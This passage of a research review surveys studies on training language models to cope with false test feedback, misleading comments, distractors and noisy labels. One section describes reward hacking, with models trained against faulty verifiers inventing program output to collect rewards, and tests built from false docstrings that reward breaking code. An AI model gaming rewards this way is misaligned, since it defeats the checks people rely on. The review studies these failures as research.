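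| Qwen3 8B, true and false | +10.6 | +6.5 | +2.9 |
| R1-Distill 8B, true only | +6.4 | +4.6 | −5.0 |
| R1-Distill 8B, true and false | +6.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |

The Qwen3 8B result is the best evidence so far that training can produce something like selective discounting. After training that included false feedback, the model improved over its revisions even when half the tests were false, and it gained about as much as before when all the tests were true. Its first-attempt scores on the problems with false tests were nearly the same after either kind of training (47.0% and 47.7%), so a general improvement in programming ability doesn't explain the difference.

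R1-Distill 8B learned less. Its score stayed above its first-attempt level for four revisions and then fell below it, perhaps because its training examples covered at most three attempts.

### Whether the model became too distrustful

Chen and colleagues suspected that Qwen3 8B had become too cautious, because its final score on LiveCodeBench was half a point lower with false feedback in its training. That difference could easily be chance, and R1-Distill 8B's score rose by about one point. A more direct measure is how often Qwen3 8B's next program passed the test it had just seen:

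| Problems | Training feedback | Passed the test when it was true | Passed the test when it was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | True only | 65.3% | 15.4% |
| All | True and false | 51.5% | 2.1% |
| More solvable | True only | 74.8% | 13.5% |
| More solvable | True and false | 74.4% | 1.6% |

A problem counts as "more solvable" if at least a quarter of the sampled series of attempts at it included a correct program. On these problems, the model almost stopped following false tests and followed true ones as often as before. The drop in following true tests occurred mainly on harder problems.

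If that loss reflects distrust, the model is discounting feedback on hard problems, where it should rely on feedback more according to the earlier trust calculation. Its own judgment is poor on these problems, and about two-thirds of its training examples had true feedback.

But distrust probably explains only part of the loss. The researchers read 50 cases in which the model failed to satisfy a true test. It usually tried to use the feedback but made the wrong change. In nine cases, it questioned correct feedback, with remarks such as "Maybe the feedback is wrong".

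The measure may also make the model trained only on true feedback look better than it is. A model that breaks a correct program to satisfy a false test can often pass the next true test just by undoing the change, as GPT-5 often did, and each reversal counts as following true feedback. The model trained on false feedback rarely broke its programs this way, so it had fewer of these easy cases.

The experiment has a limit that matters for comments. The researchers used the same rule to make the false tests for training and evaluation, so the results don't show whether the model would resist a test that was wrong for another reason, such as an outdated requirement.

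The other limit is that each false test conflicted with the problem statement, which described in ordinary language what the program should do. A model that learned to follow such descriptions would do well here, but it would also follow a false docstring over the code. The training could therefore leave the model's handling of misleading comments unchanged or make it worse.

### Training with garbled instructions

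Liu and colleagues fine-tuned six base models on 33 versions of a dataset, producing 198 models. The original dataset had 30,087 instructions, most of them about programming, each with a correct response. The researchers altered the instructions, and any docstrings in them, in nine ways. Three of these changed letters, three changed words and three changed whole sentences.

Compared with fine-tuning on the clean dataset, fine-tuning on the altered data usually reduced relative degradation by 4 to 6 percentage points, but it also lowered pass@1 on normal instructions by 1 to 3 points. The underlying averages show a smaller benefit. With all nine alterations mixed together, mean pass@1 rose from 26.3% to 26.8% on garbled instructions and fell from 30.9% to 29.9% on normal ones.

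The benefit also varied widely between models. Relative degradation fell from 28% to 11% for one version of CodeLlama-7B but rose from 12% to 15% for DeepSeek-Coder. Without that version of CodeLlama-7B, the mean improvement shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.1.

The researchers also varied the amount of data while keeping 60% of the examples garbled. Doubling the dataset cut relative degradation by 25% to 35% in four of the six models and barely changed normal scores. Tripling it brought no further improvement for most models, and using only half or a quarter of the original data made them worse on both normal and garbled instructions. So a small trial with false comments might fail only because it had too few examples.

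These results are about tolerance of noise, not discounting of false statements, because the alterations mostly preserve the meaning of each instruction. Training on altered sentences did not significantly improve on training with clean data (p = 0.46), while training on typing errors and on the mixture of all nine alterations helped most.

This kind of training could even increase a model's trust in docstrings, because it rewards the model for using them even when they are badly written. Liu and colleagues did not test false instructions, so their results can't show whether this happens.

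### Irrelevant statements in maths problems

A distractor can mislead a model even when it is true. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated maths problems in which each quantity depends on others. For example, a campus has three supermarkets of a certain chain, a science park has one more than the campus, and the model must work out how many the park has. The distractors describe other shops at other sites and aren't needed for the solution.

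The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on 30,000 problems with no, few, a medium number of, or many distractors, or a mixture of these levels. For two-step problems, "few" meant up to two distractors and "many" meant at least five. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right. The table gives the results for problems of up to 15 steps, the range used in training.

| Distractors in training | Test with distractors | Test without distractors |
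|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| Medium | 65.8% | 69.4% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| Mixture | 73.2% | 78.1% |

Training with many distractors worked best and did not lower the score on problems without them. Training with few distractors helped less and lowered that score by 15 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety.

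The large loss on clean problems after training with few distractors is hard to explain, because those training problems were the most similar to clean ones. It might be particular to one training run of a small model, and repeated runs would help show whether it is real. Still, the result gives researchers a reason to try demanding examples first. For comments, these might be false statements that a model can refute only by tracing several lines of code. But such comments are difficult in a different way from problems with many irrelevant statements, so the result may not carry over.

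The benefit was also smaller on longer problems. On problems with distractors and 16 to 22 steps, the model trained with many distractors solved 18.6%, compared with 13.2% for the model trained with none.

These problems train a model to select relevant information. The model can start from the question, find the quantities it needs and skip the rest without judging whether any statement is true. Selecting for relevance would not exclude a false comment about a function's return value, because the comment bears directly on the question.

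### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method can matter as much as the examples. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on given responses, with reinforcement learning. Its dataset, NoisyInstruct, combines questions and answers with three kinds of distractor: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and passages written to look relevant without being useful. Some examples also include a helpful hint.

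The researchers trained three models and tested them on 11 benchmarks covering reasoning, alignment, tool use and questions about documents. The table shows average scores with relevant-looking distractors, which usually did the most harm.

| Model | No extra training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning, answer rewarded | Reinforcement learning, answer and source rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
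| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

These are harmonic means, which one very low score can pull down sharply. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's 6.3 is low mostly because it scored 0.8% on one of the tool-use tests, so its apparent fourfold improvement is misleading.

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine combinations of model and distractor. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities a model already had. But they didn't fine-tune the models on the same questions without distractors, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the distractors and how much from supervised fine-tuning in general.

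In other studies, supervised fine-tuning helped. Liu and colleagues used it alone, while Zhang and colleagues followed it with training on preferred and rejected responses and reported gains of more than 50 points against difficult distractors. Differences in the starting models may explain some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues started with base models, which had much to learn from almost any instructions and responses. Lee and colleagues started with models that had already been trained extensively in reasoning, and training on the new responses could damage that ability.

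The last column of the table adds a reward for finding the useful information. The model had to copy or paraphrase it in a marked part of its answer, and a second model compared this with the hint that the researchers had prepared. Rewarding only the final answer can't distinguish a model that used the right source from one that guessed or already knew the answer. The extra reward raised these averages by about two points. (The paper also reports a 55% gain over no training for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the 11 scores it lists give a gain of 25%.)

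A similar reward could help with misleading comments. When a comment conflicts with the code, the model could earn it by citing the line that proves the comment false. This would favor checking comments over distrusting them all, because a model that ignored comments wouldn't know which line to cite.

### Whether the training carries over to new material

Many language-model systems add retrieved documents to the prompt, and some of these are irrelevant. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 450,000 general questions, each with five retrieved documents and a correct answer. They then tested the models on other subjects and formats.

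Llama 3 8B's score rose from 65% to 71% on general questions and from 75% to 82% on questions with web search results, but fell from 61% to 49% on questions that needed long answers. Most training answers were only a few words long, so the model had probably learned to answer briefly as well as to use documents.

The researchers then replaced the short answers with fuller ones that another model, Mistral-7B, had written from the same documents. This gave the best results outside the training domain. In a biomedical test where the prompt included documents known to be relevant, Llama 3.2 1B scored 69% before fine-tuning, 67% after training on short answers and 77% after training on the fuller ones.

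The target's form may matter for misleading comments too. In the `find_item` example, the target was just the number 2. A fuller target would include a trace of the loop that ends at 2 and an explanation of why the docstring is wrong. In *CodeCrash*, working step by step made most models more resistant, so training them to answer with only a number could remove some of that resistance.

However, on questions with long answers, the model trained on fuller answers included more claims that came from the documents but weren't in the correct answer. Misrahi and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the documents, although a change in writing style may explain some of it. A model can therefore get better at using the text in its prompt without getting better at rejecting the bad parts.

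The uneven transfer that Liu and colleagues found in StarCoderBase-1B also depended on direction. Training on altered words reduced the model's relative degradation on altered letters to 15%, less than half the figure after clean training. Training on altered letters did not help with altered words, where relative degradation was 15%, against 14% after clean training. Similarly, a model that learns to resist comments with false return values might still be misled by comments with outdated parameter names.

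### Comparing the controls

The four studies that trained on deliberately degraded inputs differ in which of the earlier controls they included:

| Unreliable text in training | Compared with training on clean data | Tested on new kinds of unreliable text | Scores on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong test results | Yes, but with fewer examples | No | Within about two points |
| Typing errors and rewordings | Yes | Yes, with uneven transfer | One point lower on average |
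| Irrelevant statements | Yes | No, but on longer problems | From unchanged to 15 points lower |
| Irrelevant documents and chats | No | No, but with distractors from new sources | Higher, according to the paper |

The most serious gap is the lack of tests on new kinds of text. The scores on clean inputs are more encouraging, since most of the drops were small.

Clean scores can't rule out over-discounting, however, if a model can solve the problems without the comments. The maths problems avoid this weakness because the facts needed to answer are in the same text as the distractors. But the distractors are true too, so the model has to choose by relevance. Only Chen and colleagues used true and false statements of the same kind and measured how often the model followed each.

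An equivalent test for comments would need tasks where comments help. Bug repair is one, as Vitale and colleagues showed by training with accurate comments. Bug detection may be another, since most models in *Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) improved when their training data included the programs' ordinary comments. On a common measure of how well a model ranks faulty code above sound code, GraphCodeBERT rose from 0.74 to 0.79, but CodeQwen1.5-7B fell from 0.57 to 0.55. Researchers would therefore first have to confirm that their chosen model benefits from comments.

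### Training models to simulate execution

Researchers could train models to work out what code does instead of training them on false comments. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes one method, which first fine-tunes a model on step-by-step accounts of programs running, written in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to predict what a program will print for a given input. The reward is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The programs are solutions that strong models wrote for programming competitions. The method is meant to let the model check its own solutions by simulating them.

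There is a good argument that such training should reduce reliance on comments. The correct answers come from running the program, and comments don't affect how it runs. The training should also make the model read code more accurately, which gives it more reason to trust its own reading over the comment.

However, execution training may not teach a model to discount misleading comments. Qwen3-235B's results in *TREAT* showed that a model can be good at predicting outputs and still be misled. If most comments in the training programs are true, the model gets little practice at discounting them. Execution training might also protect a model better against false hints than against generic false comments, as step-by-step reasoning did in *CodeCrash*.

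No published study appears to have measured whether execution training changes how much a model relies on comments. A simple test would be to compare a model's scores with no comments, true comments and false comments, before and after the training. If the scores rose equally in all three conditions, the model would have become better at reading code but no more resistant to false comments.

Researchers could also use this setup to run the missing experiment on false comments, by adding false comments to some of the training programs and true ones to others. Comments don't change what a program prints, so the existing answers would stay correct. Some questions would have to hide the function's body and leave only a true docstring, so that a model that ignored all comments would lose reward.

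Even a successful result might apply only to questions about what code does. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code usually detected the conflict and followed the outdated file anyway, so simulating the code better would probably not have changed what it did.

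## Training on wrong annotations as targets

In the training described so far, the unreliable text was in the input and the target was correct. This kind of training can be almost harmless. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) garbled the instructions in a fine-tuning dataset but left the responses unchanged, and the models' scores changed little and sometimes rose. But when the target is wrong, the model lowers its loss by giving the wrong output.

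Researchers call wrong training targets noisy labels. A label can be a category such as "vulnerable", a full answer, or a comment. In code summarization, for example, a model learns to write the programmer's comment for a given function.

Experiments with noisy labels test what a model learns in training, not how it treats a false comment in a prompt. In most of them, the labels are also categories or maths solutions rather than comments, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about whether models learn to discount misleading comments.

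### Why random errors can cancel out

The loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each target occurs. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 functions that search backwards, so alike that the model treats them as one case, and the model has to write a docstring for each. In 600 of them, the target correctly has the word "last". What the model learns depends on the other 400:

- If the errors vary ("first", "largest", "every" and so on), each wrong word is rare, and "last" is far ahead of all of them.
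- If all 400 have "first", then "last" leads by only 60% to 40%. Another 101 errors of the same kind would put "first" ahead.

More generally, suppose there are K possible labels and a share η of the examples have a wrong one chosen at random. The correct label then has a probability of 1 − η, and each wrong label has η/(K − 1). The correct label stays the most likely as long as

η < (K − 1)/K

With 250 possible labels and random errors, up to 99.6% of the examples could be wrong. If errors always replace a given correct label with the same wrong one, the limit is 50%, however many labels there are. With only two labels, there is just one way to be wrong, so the limit for random errors is also 50%.

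This can work without tags identifying the wrong labels, but the model has to treat similar examples as one case instead of memorizing each one, and it has to give its most likely answer. A model that sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities would be wrong 40% of the time with either kind of error.

### Wrong labels in program classification

*An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of error on code. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is clear. Each model had to identify which of 250 programming problems a Java program was written to solve, using a dataset of 75,000 programs.

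The study added two kinds of noise to the training labels. Random noise replaced between 10% and 50% of the labels with another label chosen at random. Flip noise replaced between 10% and 40% with the next label on the list, so a mislabeled solution to problem 7 always had the label for problem 8. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labeled test programs.

| Model | Parameters | Clean labels | 50% random | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
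|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 7 million | 93.0% | 56.6% | 77.6% | 56.3% |
| GIN | 7 million | 93.2% | 78.7% | 81.5% | 61.4% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 98.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 98.3% | 96.5% | 96.4% | 87.9% |
| UnixCoder | 125 million | 98.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 90.2% |

The two small models were trained from scratch, and the other three had been pre-trained on code. When half of their training labels were randomly wrong, the pre-trained models lost only about 2 points. They could have done this without recognizing wrong labels, because a model that only copied the label frequencies would give the correct label a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 0.2%, so its top answer would always be right.

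Flipped labels did more harm than random ones. For the pre-trained models, flipping 20% of labels lowered performance about as much as randomizing 50%, and flipping 40% lowered it by 8 to 12 points. At 40%, the correct label still had a majority of 60% to 40%, but with such a small lead, any mistake in grouping similar programs could put the wrong label in the majority.

The small models seem to have failed by memorizing their training data. With 50% random noise, the LSTM's accuracy on new programs peaked after about 15 passes through the data and then fell, while its training loss kept improving. CodeBERT reached its best accuracy early and kept it for many passes. Wang and colleagues credit pre-training for the difference, although the pre-trained models were also about 18 times larger.

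They also tried five methods for coping with noisy labels, which helped the small models most. With 50% random noise, the best method raised the LSTM's accuracy by 21 points, while none raised a pre-trained model's by more than 1.2 points. Pre-trained models had more room to improve when labels were flipped. With 40% of labels flipped, TracIn, which discards the training examples that most influence the model's predictions for those same examples, raised CodeBERT's accuracy from 85.6% to 97.1%. However, the researchers had given TracIn the share of labels that were wrong, which nobody knows for a real dataset.

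The methods did worse on natural errors. A hand check of 60 functions labeled as vulnerable had found 11 wrong labels. TracIn, using CodeBERT, found 6 of the 11 and wrongly flagged 6 other functions. A much simpler approach, flagging every example where the trained model disagreed with the label, found 9 and wrongly flagged 4.

Repeated errors are especially hard to detect this way. In one of the study's code summary examples, a Java method that adds search criteria to a list had a stock comment about the database table the method corresponds to. Six people rated the comment 0 out of 2, but the model's loss on it was low. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write such comments because they were so common in the training data.

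### What cleaning removed from comment datasets

Errors like that stock comment raise the question of whether to clean the data before training. In *Are We Building on the Rock?*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined four popular summarization datasets and found faults in 31% to 66% of the code-comment pairs.

Most of the errors came from formatting and extraction. One comment had a stray "p" at each end, left over from HTML tags. In another, a script had kept only the first line of a two-line sentence. The datasets also contained many duplicates and automatically generated methods with uninformative comments.

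The researchers wrote a tool to repair or remove these pairs, then trained three summarization models on the original and the cleaned data. They scored the models mainly with BLEU-4, which measures how much a generated comment overlaps with the original comment in runs of up to four words. The paper reports average gains of 27%, 21% and 24%, but these are percentages of the score after cleaning. As percentages of the score before cleaning, the usual baseline, the gains are 40%, 27% and 35%. Every model also did better when trained on the cleaned data than on a random subset of the same size.

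But the researchers cleaned the test data with the same tool, which probably inflates the gains. After training on the original data, the models described one method with "returns the value for the cell at code column index code and". Both uses of "code" came from HTML tags, and the final "and" came from sentences cut short. The models lost points for these faults because the cleaned test comments no longer had them.

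Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in a study of code search, *On the Importance of Building High-quality Training Datasets for Neural Code Search*. Code-search models find code that matches a programmer's query, and developers often train them on comments because real queries are scarce. The study cleaned a dataset of comment-code pairs, reducing it from 394,471 pairs to 192,031, and left the test data unchanged. Its main measure was mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right code comes first in the results, ½ if it comes second, and so on, averaged over all queries. On the test with the most queries, the DeepCS model scored 0.407 when trained on all the data, 0.376 on a random half and 0.512 on the cleaned half.

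These gains are more convincing, but they have little to do with false comments. The filters removed comments that didn't resemble search queries. "Use of this property requires Java 6" may be true, but few people would search for it.

### Why removing mismatched comments made no difference

In *Optimizing Datasets for Code Summarization*, Vitale, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of training on comments that don't fit their code. They took two of the datasets that Shi and colleagues had cleaned and scored each code-comment pair with SIDE, a model that rates how well a comment matches a Java method on a scale from −1 to 1. They then fine-tuned CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) on all the pairs and, separately, on only those above a certain score.

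The strictest filter kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 and removed 51% of one dataset and 54% of the other. Models trained on the remaining pairs did about as well as those trained on all the pairs, but so did models trained on a random selection of the same size. Of 18 comparisons between the strict filter and random removal, only one was statistically significant, and the effect was negligible.

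This result and the 2022 gains can both be right, because the two teams removed different things. Shi and colleagues removed broken text and noted that some of the remaining comments still contradicted the code. Vitale and colleagues started from the cleaned data, so they could not gain from removing the broken text again.

The datasets also had few badly mismatched pairs. Over 90% of pairs scored above 0.5, and removing only the rest made no significant difference either. Most of the pairs the strictest filter discarded therefore had moderate or good scores. The datasets also seem to have contained many more examples than CodeT5+ needed, since randomly removing half of them hurt its performance so little.

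The choice of models may matter too. CodeT5+ was pre-trained on code, and the pre-trained models in Wang and colleagues' study tolerated scattered errors well. One of the models that Shi and colleagues used copies the comment from the most similar function in the training data, so its output repeats any fault in that comment.

Vitale and colleagues conclude that inconsistent comments may not be much of a problem in these datasets, but their measures can't establish this for false comments. The false docstring of `find_item` differs from the true one by a single word, so a model that wrote "first" instead of "last" would score only slightly lower. SIDE may also give the two docstrings similar scores. A better evaluation would count how many of the trained model's comments are false, for instance by running tests based on them, as CASCADE does to find inconsistent documentation.

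A comment can be true and still be a bad training target. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, checked 383 training examples for models that review code changes and judged 184 of them (48%) unsuitable. In 98 of these, the reviewer asked for no change; in 25, the comment was unclear; and in 61, it depended on information missing from the input, such as code elsewhere in the file. Nothing in the input predicts the comments in the last group, so a model can only guess at them, and in training they have much the same effect as random errors.

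Filtering out such examples is difficult. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini to pick out the suitable ones, the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.65, against 0.55 for random choice. Current models might do better than these older ones, but no model can judge a comment that depends on code it hasn't seen.

### How much wrong code a model tolerates

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, looked for the point at which wrong answers in the training data start to do serious harm. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions about code, finance, health or law, with 6,000 examples in each training set. Between 10% and 90% of the answers were wrong. A language model then graded the trained model's answers to 100 new questions per subject. The table gives the results for code, where all the wrong training answers were obviously wrong. (Some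 rows in the paper add up to slightly less than 100%.)

| Wrong training answers | Excellent | Good | Acceptable | Poor or dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24% | 60% | 12% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% | 67% | 9% | 3% |
| 25% | 17% | 62% | 13% | 5% |
| 50% | 18% | 47% | 21% | 10% |
| 75% | 11% | 28% | 30% | 29% |
| 90% | 8% | 19% | 22% | 49% |

When 90% of the training answers were wrong, about half of the model's answers were poor or dangerous. For example, when asked for a support form, it wrote code that inserted the user's text directly into a database command, which would let an attacker run other commands.

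The paper is inconsistent about the effect of small amounts of wrong data. According to its abstract, 10% to 25% wrong data is enough to degrade performance dramatically, but its results section describes the effect as insignificant. For code, the table supports the results section. With 100 questions, a result of 3% or 5% can't be distinguished from the 4% for the model without fine-tuning.

The researchers conclude that at least half of the data must be correct for a model to perform well. The code results roughly fit this, but they don't establish a threshold, because the study tested only five proportions and the share of bad answers rose steadily between 50% and 90%. The study also didn't include a model fine-tuned on entirely correct data. The graphs use the original GPT-4o for that point, so they can't separate the harm done by wrong answers from the effects of fine-tuning itself.

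A turning point near 50% may also be partly due to how the researchers tested the models, which always chose the most likely token at each step. The probability of wrong answers could have risen steadily without changing the output, as long as correct answers remained more likely.

GPT-4o is an old model, and it already answered 96% of the code questions acceptably before fine-tuning. A weaker model, or a task that was new to the model, might have a very different limit. The kind of error also matters. When 75% of the legal training answers were obviously wrong, 41% of the model's answers were poor or dangerous, compared with only 10% when the same share were subtly wrong. Subtle errors in the training data may have done less damage, or the grader may have missed more of the subtle errors in the model's answers. Most false comments are closer to the subtle kind.

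### Correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers

Krestnikov's maths experiment, mentioned earlier, used equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions to distinguish whether a model favors correct information or repeats whatever is most common. A score based on final answers can't show which is happening. The training data had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. The wrong solutions contained either random errors or one false rule for each type of problem.

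The score is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

Copying the training frequencies gives exactly 50%, so a higher score means that the model favors the correct solution more than its frequency warrants.

| Parameters | Share, random errors | Pairwise score, random errors | Share, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
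| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

With random errors, only the largest model favored the correct solution, and only modestly. The figure was almost the same (59.4%) for a model of that size trained on a second dataset, in which each problem had one solution, either correct or wrong.

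With one false rule, no model favored the correct solution. The shares were slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter and models tend to give shorter texts higher probability. Among problems where both solutions had the same length, the largest model's share was 49.3%.

Small models put some of their probability on wrong solutions that never appeared in training, so the correct solution's low share in small models trained with random errors doesn't mean that they preferred wrong solutions. In a related test with no errors in the data, the correct solution's share was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest.

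### Why the pairwise score is misleading

Most earlier research used a pairwise score, which measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to a single wrong one. By this measure, every model in the table seems to strongly favor correct solutions.

A random error, however, can take many forms, about 12 per problem in this experiment. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but not which error belongs to which problem. It assigns a probability of 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each of the 12 wrong ones. The correct solution then wins every comparison with a wrong one, even though the wrong ones together are just as probable.

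For the largest model, the pairwise score was 37.4 points above chance, while the share was only 9.0 points above it, so the pairwise score overstated the preference about fourfold. This distortion doesn't arise with a false rule, because a false rule allows only one wrong solution per problem.

Krestnikov confirmed the explanation by training the smallest model with different numbers of false rules. With one rule for each type of problem, the pairwise score was 47%. With two rules, chosen at random for each problem, it rose to 79%, but the correct solution's share stayed at 48%. The first version of the paper presented this increase as evidence that models filter out errors that are harder to describe compactly, a claim Krestnikov has since withdrawn.

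Spreading the errors over many forms still has a practical benefit. When the largest models generated their own solutions by always choosing the most likely next token, they got 52.8% of problems right after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a false rule. This gap came from a much smaller difference in the shares, because a correct answer only has to be more likely than each wrong answer separately.

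An experiment with false comments could have the same flaw as the pairwise score. If researchers gave each function a different false docstring and then compared the true one with a single false one, the true docstring would probably score higher even if the model had learned nothing about which docstrings to rely on.

### When a model can predict the errors

Krestnikov's later experiments, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, suggest that the result depends on how well a model can predict the error. Each false solution came from the same set of about 17 possibilities. When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was between 54.5% and 56.8%. When the last digit of one number in the problem largely determined the choice, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%.

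In a direct comparison at 474 million parameters, the correct solution still beat the false one from the training data by 65% to 35%, so the loss of probability doesn't mean that the models had adopted the false solutions. The rest of the lost probability went to other wrong solutions. Krestnikov could not tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or had only become less confident in the correct answer.

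How often an error appears in the training data also matters. When 60% of the training solutions followed a false rule, a model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90%. As mentioned earlier, only one false rule lost ground to the correct solution. That rule changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

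Errors in real comments are probably somewhere between random and predictable. Outdated comments can be wrong in many ways, so their errors may partly cancel out. Copied and automatically generated comments repeat the same error in similar places, which makes the error easier for a model to learn. Anyone planting false comments could make the errors as consistent as they liked.

However, these models were small and trained only on maths. A large code model starts with far more knowledge of how programs work, which could help it reject even a consistent error. There appears to be no comparable experiment on code comments.

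### Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

The number of wrong targets is fixed in supervised training, but in reinforcement learning a model produces its own answers and can learn to produce the ones that are rewarded by mistake. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They built various errors into the verifier, a program that checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, with broadly similar results.

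| Error in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Accepts some wrong answers or rejects some correct ones at random | Slower, but with a similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, but with a similar final score |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Score stops rising too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Score stops rising too early |
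| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Score falls almost to zero |

Rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm, even when the rejections followed a rule, because the models could learn to avoid whatever caused them. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

Accepting wrong answers was worse. When the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one, almost every answer earned a reward by about training step 50, so the reward provided little signal for improving accuracy.

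The two words had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. After "Certainly", the models mostly solved the problem properly. Rewarding "python" taught them to write Python-like code, which they couldn't run, and then make up its output.

The verifier's overall error rate did not predict how well training went. Training went worse when the researchers made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided verifier initially made fewer mistakes. The models had probably learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

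Using a correct verifier for one training step in ten largely solved the problem in cases where scores had only stopped rising. The researchers had to use the correct verifier for every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python".

Code models are often rewarded for passing tests, and tests based on false documentation can be systematically wrong. Suppose a developer has a model write tests from the false docstring of `find_item`, then uses them as the reward for repairing the function. The tests would always accept a forward loop and reject the correct backward one, so a model could earn the full reward only by breaking the function. Chen and colleagues avoided this by basing their rewards on separate, correct tests.

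## Training examples marked as unreliable

In the training experiments described so far, nothing in the data distinguished wrong examples from correct ones. But researchers who add false comments on purpose could mark them with a tag, a warning or an instruction. No published study appears to have tried this with code comments. Researchers have tested such marks on false facts and on unwanted behavior, with mixed results.

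### Teaching a model which tag to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Pythia 2.8B on invented names for famous people. Each definition consisted of a tag, an invented name and a real one, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings, so they meant nothing to the model at first. Separate training examples consisted of questions and answers about the invented names. For instance, the answer to a question about what xyz did was "Queen".

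The dataset covered 4,000 people, with six questions about each, and training had two stages.

| Stage | Definitions with the reliable tag | Definitions with the unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1: definitions and questions | The answers always fit the person named | The answers never fit the person named |
| 2: new definitions, no questions | Only the tag suggests they are useful | Only the tag suggests they are useless |

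In the first stage, the model could learn that definitions with one tag were useful and definitions with the other weren't. The second stage used new people and invented names. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model questions about those names and counted the answers that fit the definitions. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random tags and names.

The model's answers fit new definitions better when the definitions had the reliable tag. Its training loss was almost the same for both tags, so it had memorized both sets of definitions equally well as text, but it used the ones tagged reliable more when answering questions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later examples.

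The discounting here happens during training, not when the model reads a false statement in the prompt. The effect disappeared when the definitions appeared in the prompt beside the questions.

### Limits of the tags

The model still absorbed some of the false definitions. After the first stage, it did slightly worse on names with a false definition than on names with no definition, although the training questions contradicted every false definition. The researchers suggest that the model associated the two names simply because they appeared together.

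When asked directly for the person behind an invented name, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen when they combined the two stages into one. Because of this result, it is hard to say that the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. The gap between the reliable and unreliable tags is a firmer finding.

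The researchers also made the tags less reliable. When a tag was right only half the time, the model ignored it and relied on whether the definition fit the training questions. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on the questions. It absorbed false definitions with the tag that usually marked true ones more than it absorbed true definitions with the tag that usually marked false ones.

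The effect became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It appeared only when the real name came last in the definition.

### Why a tag can change learning

One possible explanation involves gradients, which give the direction in which each training example pushes the model's parameters. The researchers compared the gradient of a definition, g₁, with the gradient of a question about the same name, g₂:

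cosine similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

The result is 1 if both push the parameters in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. The result was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on them. Learning one of those definitions would therefore do more to improve the model's answers about the name it defines.

The model might instead store both kinds of definition but look up only the reliable ones when it answers. The researchers tested this by training a simple classifier on the model's activations as it answered questions. The classifier couldn't tell which tag a name's definition had carried, which is some evidence against a lookup based on the tag. It is still unclear why the gradients line up as they do.

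### Replications and more natural cues

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same effect in three other language models, on a second dataset about films and books, and in a small image classifier. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) credits a 2023 study by Berglund and colleagues with a similar finding about reliable sources. No independent team appears to have repeated the two-stage experiment itself.

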